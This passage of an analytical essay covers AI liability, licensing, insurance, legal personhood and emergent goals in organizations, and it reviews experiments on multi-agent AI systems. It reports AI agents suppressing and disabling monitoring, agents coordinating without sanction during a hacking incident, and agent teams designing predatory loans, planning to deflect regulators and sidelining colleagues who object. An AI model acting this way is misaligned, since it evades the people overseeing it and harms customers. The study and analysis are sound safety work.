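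In the United States, liability for AI depends mostly on general state law. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, rules out arguments like Air Canada's. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously, but can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause. Another California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, but it doesn't compensate victims. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

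On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public and of being a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that endangers the community at large (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and take away profits from its risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

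Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, reports that Attorney General Bonta rejected the idea of passing "the blame to machines" and called the attack one of 80 known incidents. The case against OpenAI is at an early stage, but a court order can make a company test more safely even if the company could never pay for the worst outcome. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that Anthropic considers liability for autonomous AI an open legal question.

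### Licensing and Utah's prescribing pilot

A regulator that issues licenses can screen a provider before anyone gets hurt, and can stop it later by withdrawing the license. This works even if the provider has no assets. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that applies the idea to Nolla Health's AI system, which can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit.

According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the AI system in Utah's pilot can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and after that a physician reviews only a weekly sample.

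These stages are good at catching common mistakes and much worse at catching rare ones. If the system made a serious mistake with one patient in 200, there would be a 61 percent chance that none of the first 100 patients was affected, and an 8 percent chance that none of the first 500 was. The short list of mild treatments is probably the more important safeguard, since it limits the harm any mistake can do.

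Copying makes licensing more efficient in some ways. A medical board has to examine every doctor separately, but testing one copy of an AI model gives a regulator evidence about every copy, and withdrawing one license can stop them all. However, a license becomes less reliable the more the version in use differs from the version that passed the test. If a company replaced its model after the 500th patient, the regulator would have to repeat the early stages to get the same evidence about the new one.

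Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents working in law, finance or critical infrastructure may need something like an occupational license, with special training for each field. A White House report, *Occupational Licensing* (2015), found that licensing human workers often raises prices, while most studies did not find that it improves quality.

### Identifiers and audit logs

All these mechanisms work better if people can tell which agent did what, and for whom. Legal identity had to be invented for people too. Hadfield and Koh mention that the Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames as early as the fourth century BC, partly to collect taxes. Companies today have to register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts, but AI agents have no comparable system.

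Under one proposal, every agent that makes contracts would be registered to a person or company that is liable for everything it does, somewhat as a license plate identifies a car's owner no matter who was driving. Hadfield and Koh see a legal obstacle, because few legal systems hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent. An employer is normally liable only for what an employee had actual or apparent authority to do, and it is hard to say what an agent told to "go make $1 million" has authority to do.

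An identifier would also need to record the version of the model and its instructions, or investigators could examine a different system from the one that caused the harm. Identifiers help mainly with agents that deal openly with others, because an agent that breaks into a server with stolen credentials has no reason to show its registration.

Audit logs can help in those cases, but only if someone reads them, as Anthropic's late discovery shows. The agent must also be unable to tamper with them. According to Boone, California's complaint says that OpenAI found some of its internal agents able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Pei (2025) in which cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players who can manipulate their own records.

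A log of actions may not be enough either. Hydari and Muzaffar use the term "rule debt" for decision rules that move out of a company's official systems and into informal instructions to agents. For example, an insurance employee might give an agent a one-sentence instruction about which claims to pass to a human. If nobody keeps old versions of that instruction, an auditor can see which claims the agent passed on but not whether it followed the rule in force that day.

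### Insurance and bonds

Compulsory insurance addresses the judgment-proof problem because the insurer has the assets that the provider lacks. In the first example, an insurer that covers the whole harm of 100 must charge at least 10 without precautions and at least 2 with them. At those prices, the provider prefers to spend 5 on precautions and 2 on insurance rather than 10 on insurance alone. It would not buy this insurance voluntarily, since going uninsured costs it only 1 on average. The insurer must also be able to check the precautions, or it will charge careful and careless providers the same.

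Shared models make AI hard to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 services, each with a 2 percent chance of causing a loss of 100 in a year, and charges each a premium of 2. If the failures are independent, it can expect about 20 claims a year, which its premiums just cover. If all the services run on the same model and fail together, it has no claims in most years and 1,000 in one year out of 50, which would cost 50 times its annual premiums. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies.

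A bond is money that a provider deposits or guarantees in advance and loses if it causes harm. The provider with assets of 10 would take precautions if it also had to put up 53, because it would then have 63 to lose. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that when Texas began to require bonds from oil and gas producers, about 6 percent of them left the industry immediately. The producers that left tended to have poor environmental records, and pollution problems then declined sharply. This is good evidence that bonds can work, at least where the harm is familiar enough for a regulator to set the amount. Bonds also favor large companies, which would reduce the number of competing services that CAIS depends on.

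### Should an AI agent be a legal person?

Hadfield and Koh also discuss treating AI agents like corporations, which are legal persons though not human. An agent could sue and be sued in its own name, but it would need assets a court could seize. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that AI systems able to own property and make contracts would have something to lose from conflict with people.

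That argument depends on what the agent values, which nobody can reliably verify. A fine deters a corporation because its owners lose money and its managers may lose their jobs. Taking money from an agent would change its behavior only if it cared about the money, or if it served a person who did.

The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might eventually become "electronic persons". More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea the following year. In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned that people could use such legal persons to shield themselves from liability. A developer could give a risky agent assets of 10 and keep the profits elsewhere, much as Carlton did with his taxis. A law could require the agent to hold more, but that would amount to a bond, which the developer could post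 without making the agent a person.

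## Do organizations of limited members pursue goals of their own?

The law treats corporations as persons whether or not they have goals. When people attribute a goal to an organization, for example by complaining that a ministry is protecting its budget, they usually mean what the people in charge want. But if an organization can pursue a goal that none of its members chose, a system of AI services might too, even if developers had carefully limited every service.

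### Drexler's claim about utility functions

Drexler argues that a system of AI services need not behave like a single agent. Many people in AI safety had assumed that a group of rational AI systems could be modeled as one agent with one utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. They based this on a proof by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

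A group can have inconsistent preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose three voters are choosing between a north, an east and a south site for a power plant. The first ranks them north, east, south; the second east, south, north; and the third south, north, east. By two votes to one, the group prefers north to east, east to south, and south to north. No set of numbers can rank the sites that way, so the group has no utility function, although each voter has one.

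Drexler adds that no standard way exists to combine the utilities of several agents, and that rational agents can reach a result that is worse for all of them. Some services may also be rivals, and a customer can consult either side. A service that works as a fixed function, such as a translator, cannot change its behavior to support another system's plan.

A system of services need not maximize anything, but it could still push steadily toward some outcome. Consider ten fishing boats that share a stock of fish. An extra day at sea earns a boat 100 and reduces the fleet's future catches by 150, or 15 per boat. Its owner therefore gains 85 by going out, while the fleet loses 50. Every owner goes out and the stock shrinks, although none of them wants it to.

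The fleet also gets around obstacles, somewhat as an agent would. If the government bans one type of net, the owners look for another that catches as many fish, and the decline continues. Each owner plans even though the fleet as a whole does not, so cleverer owners would make the decline harder to stop.

Drexler accepts part of this. He considers it a real concern that problematic agent-like behavior could emerge unintentionally, since evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler ones. He expects perverse interactions among services to be routine, and hopes that researchers will have learned from many of them before the stakes become very high. But researchers can only learn from the cases they notice, and some problems, such as a shrinking fish stock, can go unnoticed for years.

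### Niskanen's bureau

*The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), by the economist William Niskanen, presents a well-known model of an organization that drifts away from what its sponsor wants. The model assumes that the heads of government bureaus try to get the largest possible budget. Niskanen argued that officials with very different motives, not just greedy ones, will do this because salary, reputation, power and the ability to change things all increase with the budget.

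A bureau sells its whole output to the legislature for a single sum, which lets it make an all-or-nothing offer. It also knows its costs better than the legislature, which doesn't know them. Suppose Q units of output are worth 10Q − Q² to the legislature and cost 6Q to produce.

| Output | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
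| 5 | 25 | 30 | −5 |

The efficient output is 2 units, where the net benefit is largest. A third unit would add 6 to the cost but only 5 to the benefit. The bureau produces 4, the largest output whose benefit still covers its cost. To stop the legislature from choosing 2, it has to hide that 2 units cost only 12. Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, explains that in this model the bureau exaggerates the cost of every smaller output. If it claims that 2 units would cost 16, the legislature sees nothing to gain by asking for less.

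The loss comes from the third and fourth units, which together cost 12 but are worth only 8. An auditor looking for inefficiency would find none, because 4 units really do cost 24 to produce. A private monopolist who had to charge the same price for every unit would instead sell too few units, stopping at 1.

If the cost falls to 4 per unit, the bureau asks for 25 and produces 5 units, because the benefit peaks at 25 at that output. Those units could be produced for 20, so the officials now have 5 to spare and no reason to look for savings. Niskanen thought this could explain why bureaus both try to cut costs and waste large amounts of money. Bureaus have to be careful when they are new or their costs have just risen, but not when demand is growing fast.

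Niskanen thought a bureau with close competitors would be relatively efficient, and he criticized reformers for merging bureaus that did similar work. If a rival offered 2 units for 13, the legislature would gain 3 by accepting, whereas it would gain nothing from the original bureau. His later book developing the theory also proposed using private firms for work such as delivering mail. Drexler favors the same remedy, competition, for AI services, and in both cases it fails when the supposed rivals coordinate.

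An AI system has no salary or career to give it a reason to expand, but training could supply one. If developers reward an orchestrator for the quality of finished work and ignore the computing it uses, it has a reason to keep adding agents until another one brings no benefit. In the table, this happens at an output of 5, where the cost exceeds the benefit by 5. Even Niskanen's bureau stops earlier, because its budget has to cover its costs. The owner could fix this by charging the orchestrator for computing, but would have to notice the problem first.

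### Do officials really maximize budgets?

The political scientists André Blais and Stéphane Dion collected tests of the model in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991). Agencies usually ask for more money than they had the year before, and ambitious requests tend to bring larger increases. There is much less support for the motive the model assumes, because officials in fast-growing agencies don't seem to earn much more or advance much faster than those elsewhere.

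Requests for more money are weak evidence of motive. An official who believes in vaccination will ask for a larger vaccination budget, and so will one who expects the legislature to cut her request.

Niskanen later revised the assumption, accepting that officials care less about the total budget than about the discretionary part, which is what remains after the necessary costs of the work. In the example with a cost of 6 per unit, the discretionary budget is (10Q − Q²) − 6Q, or 4Q − Q², which is largest when Q is 2. The revised bureau therefore produces the efficient output, charges 16 for it and spends the extra 4 on larger staffs or nicer offices. The legislature gains nothing in either version, but this small change in what officials are assumed to want changes the predicted result from too much output without waste to the efficient output with waste.

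Patrick Dunleavy proposed a rival to Niskanen's theory in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991). Much of a bureau's budget goes straight to other people, so the head of a pensions department gains little if pensions double, and may have to manage more clerks. Dunleavy argued that senior officials would rather do interesting policy work in a small office close to ministers, so they reshape their bureaus by handing routine work to other bodies. His theory can explain why officials sometimes accept a smaller organization, which is hard to explain with Niskanen's.

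Dunleavy had a good example in Britain. From 1988 the government moved most civil servants from central departments into separate agencies that ran services such as passports and benefits, and senior officials did little to resist. But the reform came from the prime minister's advisers, who wanted better management, so we can't tell how much the officials' preferences influenced it.

### Do organizations outlive their purpose?

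If organizations had goals of their own, survival would be an obvious candidate. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman listed 175 organizations in the American federal government in 1923 and found that 148, or about 85 percent, still existed in 1973. The government organizations disappeared at a lower rate than businesses failed.

His method could not detect organizations that Congress or a president created after 1923 and abolished before 1973. David Lewis avoided this problem in 2002 by following American agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 62 percent of them had been terminated. Agencies were more likely to be terminated after their founders' political opponents came to power. The two studies also define agencies and their termination differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

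Survival alone is also weak evidence that an organization pursues goals of its own. A coast guard can last two centuries because ships keep sinking. The better test is what happens when an organization has finished its job.

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, better known as the March of Dimes, is the classic case. Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 to fight polio, and it paid for much of the research behind Jonas Salk's vaccine. The vaccine came into general use in 1955, and in 1958 the foundation turned to birth defects and arthritis instead of closing. It had thousands of local chapters, a famous name and a very effective way of raising money, all useful against other diseases. The sociologist David Sills, who studied its volunteers at the time, found that many of them valued the work and companionship for their own sake.

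The members' own goals are therefore enough to explain the foundation's survival. Many of them wanted to continue and had the means to do it. The original purpose was easy to replace because it was only one of their reasons for being there. The people who own or depend on AI services may have similar reasons to keep them running, even though the services themselves don't enjoy one another's company.

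### Goals that no member holds

In Niskanen's bureau and the March of Dimes, someone inside the organization wanted roughly what it pursued. A group can also move toward something that nobody in it wants or has even considered.

The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms can look like profit-maximizers even if their owners have no idea how to maximize profit. If thousands of drivers leave a city on randomly chosen roads, and only one road has gas stations, the cars on all the other roads will run out of fuel within hours. An observer might wrongly conclude that the drivers still moving had planned well. Similarly, firms that happen to cover their costs survive, and others imitate them.

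Selection could work quickly on AI services because developers can copy a successful service exactly, whereas a firm that imitates a rival may copy the wrong things. Suppose half the services on a market give frank advice and half flatter their users. Each month, customers keep 80 percent of the frank services and 90 percent of the flattering ones. After a year, about four fifths of the surviving services flatter their users, even if no developer intended this and most customers say they prefer frankness.

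Users' attachment can also keep a particular model in use. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying customers within days because many of them complained, and retired it in 2026. The model did nothing to bring about its return, which would not have happened if people had found it easier to give up.

Alchian's argument has limits. A firm needs only a positive profit to survive, not the highest possible one, so selection can leave a lot of waste in place. Selection also works only if successful behavior persists. When customers' tastes or the developers' models change every few months, last year's survivors may have no advantage.

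Managers have to turn a broad aim into targets that their staff can act on, and the staff can end up pursuing the targets instead of the aim. Suppose a bank's head office needs 100 new accounts from a branch, and each of three layers of management adds 10 percent to be safe. The staff then have to open 133 accounts, though nobody chose that number and perhaps nobody knows whether that many people in the town want an account.

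Wells Fargo set demanding sales quotas to get its customers to use more of its products. Employees who couldn't meet the quotas opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank paid $3 billion in 2020 to settle the resulting investigations. The executives wanted real sales and the clerks wanted to keep their jobs, but together they produced widespread fraud that harmed both.

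The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit examine groups that have to give reasons for their decisions. Suppose a committee of three will launch a product only if it works, is safe and is affordable, and each member doubts a different one of these conditions.

| Member | Works? | Safe? | Affordable? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
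| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on each condition and follows the results, it launches a product that all three members oppose. If it votes on the launch directly, it rejects the product even though a majority thinks each condition is met. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule that treats members equally and handles every question in the same way can guarantee consistent answers to connected questions. In *Group Agency* (2011), they conclude that to stay consistent, a group may have to adopt views its members reject, and that it can therefore count as an agent in its own right.

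A single decision is not yet a goal, and a human committee can easily revisit one, since someone will probably notice that everyone looks unhappy and suggest another vote. An orchestrator that asks several AI checkers about each condition, and launches if most of them approve each one, could launch even if most checkers would oppose launching. Developers can prevent this by also asking each checker whether to launch, or by letting any serious doubt about safety block the launch.

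### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, applied this kind of reasoning to whole markets in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person or AI system causing it. A "robust agent-agnostic process" continues in much the same way whoever carries it out. For example, the fish stock continues to be depleted when one owner sells his boat to another.

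In the "production web" stories, companies replace their managers with AI because automated companies negotiate faster and more creatively. Companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing start trading mostly with one another, until they can operate without input from the rest of the economy. At first each AI chief executive consults its board regularly, but the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to consult less often. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting back on consultation, but they can't reach an agreement, and antitrust law might forbid one. The companies keep expanding and eventually use up land, water and air that people need to live.

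Other AI researchers asked where the shareholders lose control. A company whose AI serves its shareholders faithfully would also automate and trade efficiently, but it could still hand over the proceeds whenever the shareholders asked. Competition affects how much a company produces and reinvests, but not what its owners do with the wealth. A faithful AI chief executive would warn its board that the water was running out, and would have every reason to help negotiate a treaty. On this view, the stories depend on an unstated assumption that the AI systems don't do what their owners want, which is the ordinary alignment problem.

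Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. An AI system may satisfy its board given what competitors are doing, and still make many small trade-offs that the board regrets. He noted that multiplying 1 by itself a million times gives 1, while doing the same with 0.9999 gives practically zero. The arithmetic applies to a company only if the small losses compound and nobody corrects them. Errors in different directions would partly cancel out, and a board that sees its town's river drying up may well intervene.

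The disagreement is therefore largely about bargaining. If AI makes it much easier for companies and governments to reach and enforce agreements, each board can slow down knowing the others will too. But AI systems that faithfully serve their owners could still produce an outcome nobody wanted if AI speeds up competition more than negotiation. Making each system obey its owner more closely helps with only part of this problem, because the board in Critch's story already gets the speed it asked for.

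A more reassuring reply is that real firms optimize badly. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested this in large Indian textile companies, whose plants often had no system for tracking stock or recording why machines broke down. The researchers gave some plants free advice on standard management practices, and productivity at those plants rose by 17 percent within a year. The companies had competitors and wanted profits, yet they had missed this large gain for years. A market of such firms moves toward profit slowly and clumsily, which gives regulators and customers time to react.

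Competitors and laws also restrain firms, but competitors do so only in some respects. A competitor can stop a company from overcharging its customers while making it harder for that company to spend money on cleaner air. In the production web, competition causes the problem, so most of the restraint has to come from law. AI may also make firms somewhat less clumsy. An AI manager that learned to run one textile plant well could run a thousand others the next day, so the poor optimization of human firms gives little reason to expect the same of automated ones.

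### Experiments with AI organizations

The production web is a hypothetical scenario, but researchers have started to test whether AI agents that behave well alone also behave well in a group. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with organizations of agents that had different roles and a common goal. They tested five models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 12 tasks in which the most profitable solution conflicts with ethical behavior.

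In each of ten tasks, a consultancy had to write a proposal for a client. The scenarios were all based on conduct that American federal agencies had penalized, such as the Wells Fargo scandal. The agents worked as managers, specialists and interns, and sent one another emails. The single agent received the same list of roles and had to simulate a discussion among them. Language models from several providers then scored each proposal for business value and for how well it followed principles from the constitution Anthropic uses to train its Claude models.

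In one scenario, a bank wants more profit from loans, and its data suggest that it earns the most from poor and minority customers who keep refinancing and paying late fees. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target these customers and proposed services to improve customers' finances. Its proposal scored 2 out of 7 for business value and 7 out of 7 for ethics. An organization of agents running on the same model proposed using zip codes to find low-income customers and selling them loans designed for repeated refinancing. It also planned paperwork to defend the practice against regulators. Its proposal scored 5.5 for business value and 2.5 for ethics.

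Across the ten consulting scenarios, organizations of Opus 4.1 agents scored 2.92 points lower for ethics than single agents, on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and refusals got top marks for ethics, but the gap was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues left the refusals out. The organizations scored higher for business value, partly because the graders defined it so that a proposal lost points for replacing the client's problem with a more ethical one.

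The researchers also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a single agent or an organization had written them. They told the raters to judge what a proposal would do if someone carried it out, and to ignore cautious wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, proposals from single agents averaged 0.72 and those from organizations 0.38. The language models had given the same proposals average ratings of 0.85 and 0.42, so the human ratings showed the same difference, though somewhat smaller. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were not experts in ethics.

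#### How the constraint got lost

The organizations pursued the profit that the client's instructions asked for, not a new goal of their own, but they lacked the restraint that the same model showed when it worked alone. An agent responsible for financial projections or web searches concentrated on its own task and left the ethics of the whole plan to others. Agents that objected often got no reply. When some refused to take part, the rest stopped emailing them and continued without them. This was a form of selection inside the organization, because only the willing agents contributed to the final proposal. Agents also tended to help their colleagues by adding a caveat to a harmful idea instead of rejecting it, as an obliging employee might.

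The two software tasks show a related problem. In one, agents built a program to recommend news articles, using data in which false stories attracted more views. On one team, an agent promised in the documentation to minimize misinformation, but another had written code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. Of the team's top 50 recommendations, 88 percent were misinformation, compared with 20 percent for a single agent. This may have been closer to an ordinary interface error than a moral lapse, because the score is named "priority" in the code, which would make sense in a list of articles for a moderator to check. In another run, an agent that had designed a more balanced ranking method approved a colleague's plan that maximized misinformation.

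Changing the organization's structure made little difference. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents in hierarchies, flat groups and other arrangements. The number of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered much more. The researchers also state that simple review-based remedies did not close the gap, but they give no results for these trials.

The choice of model mattered most. The table compares organizations with single agents on a scale from 0 to 1, for Opus 4.1 and for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released three months later.

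| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Treating sepsis patients | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly closed in two of the three settings, and the business advantage almost disappeared too. In those two settings, the organizations of Opus 4.1 agents had apparently gained most of their extra business value by doing things that a single agent would not. Shen and colleagues suspect, but don't know, that Anthropic trained the newer model more thoroughly for work involving email. If they are right, good behavior learned in training can carry over to groups in familiar settings, but the news task suggests that it may not carry over in others.

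Claude Sonnet 4 showed a gap similar to that of Opus 4.1, but OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a group, and GPT-5-mini had trouble formatting emails correctly. An earlier version of the study was titled *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. The title now says "can be" instead of "are", and the change is justified. Shen and colleagues now claim only that there are realistic cases in which a model's good behavior doesn't carry over to an organization. They tested just two kinds of organization, and real clients would supply far more documents than the experiment did.

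Tests of single services can't detect retry storms, and even this narrow claim suggests they can also miss unethical behavior. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues more generally that a group may lack a safety property that all its members have, such as being easy to monitor, and may have dangerous abilities that none of them has. A buyer who combines ten well-tested services would therefore have to test the combination too, and test it again after replacing any of the ten.

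Agents can also start to coordinate when nobody has organized them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, found unsanctioned coordination among the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face attack. Drexler's fixed functions could not have done this, because they can't negotiate or adapt to one another's plans. But customers often want agents that can do both, and Drexler's argument against collusion is much weaker once developers supply them.
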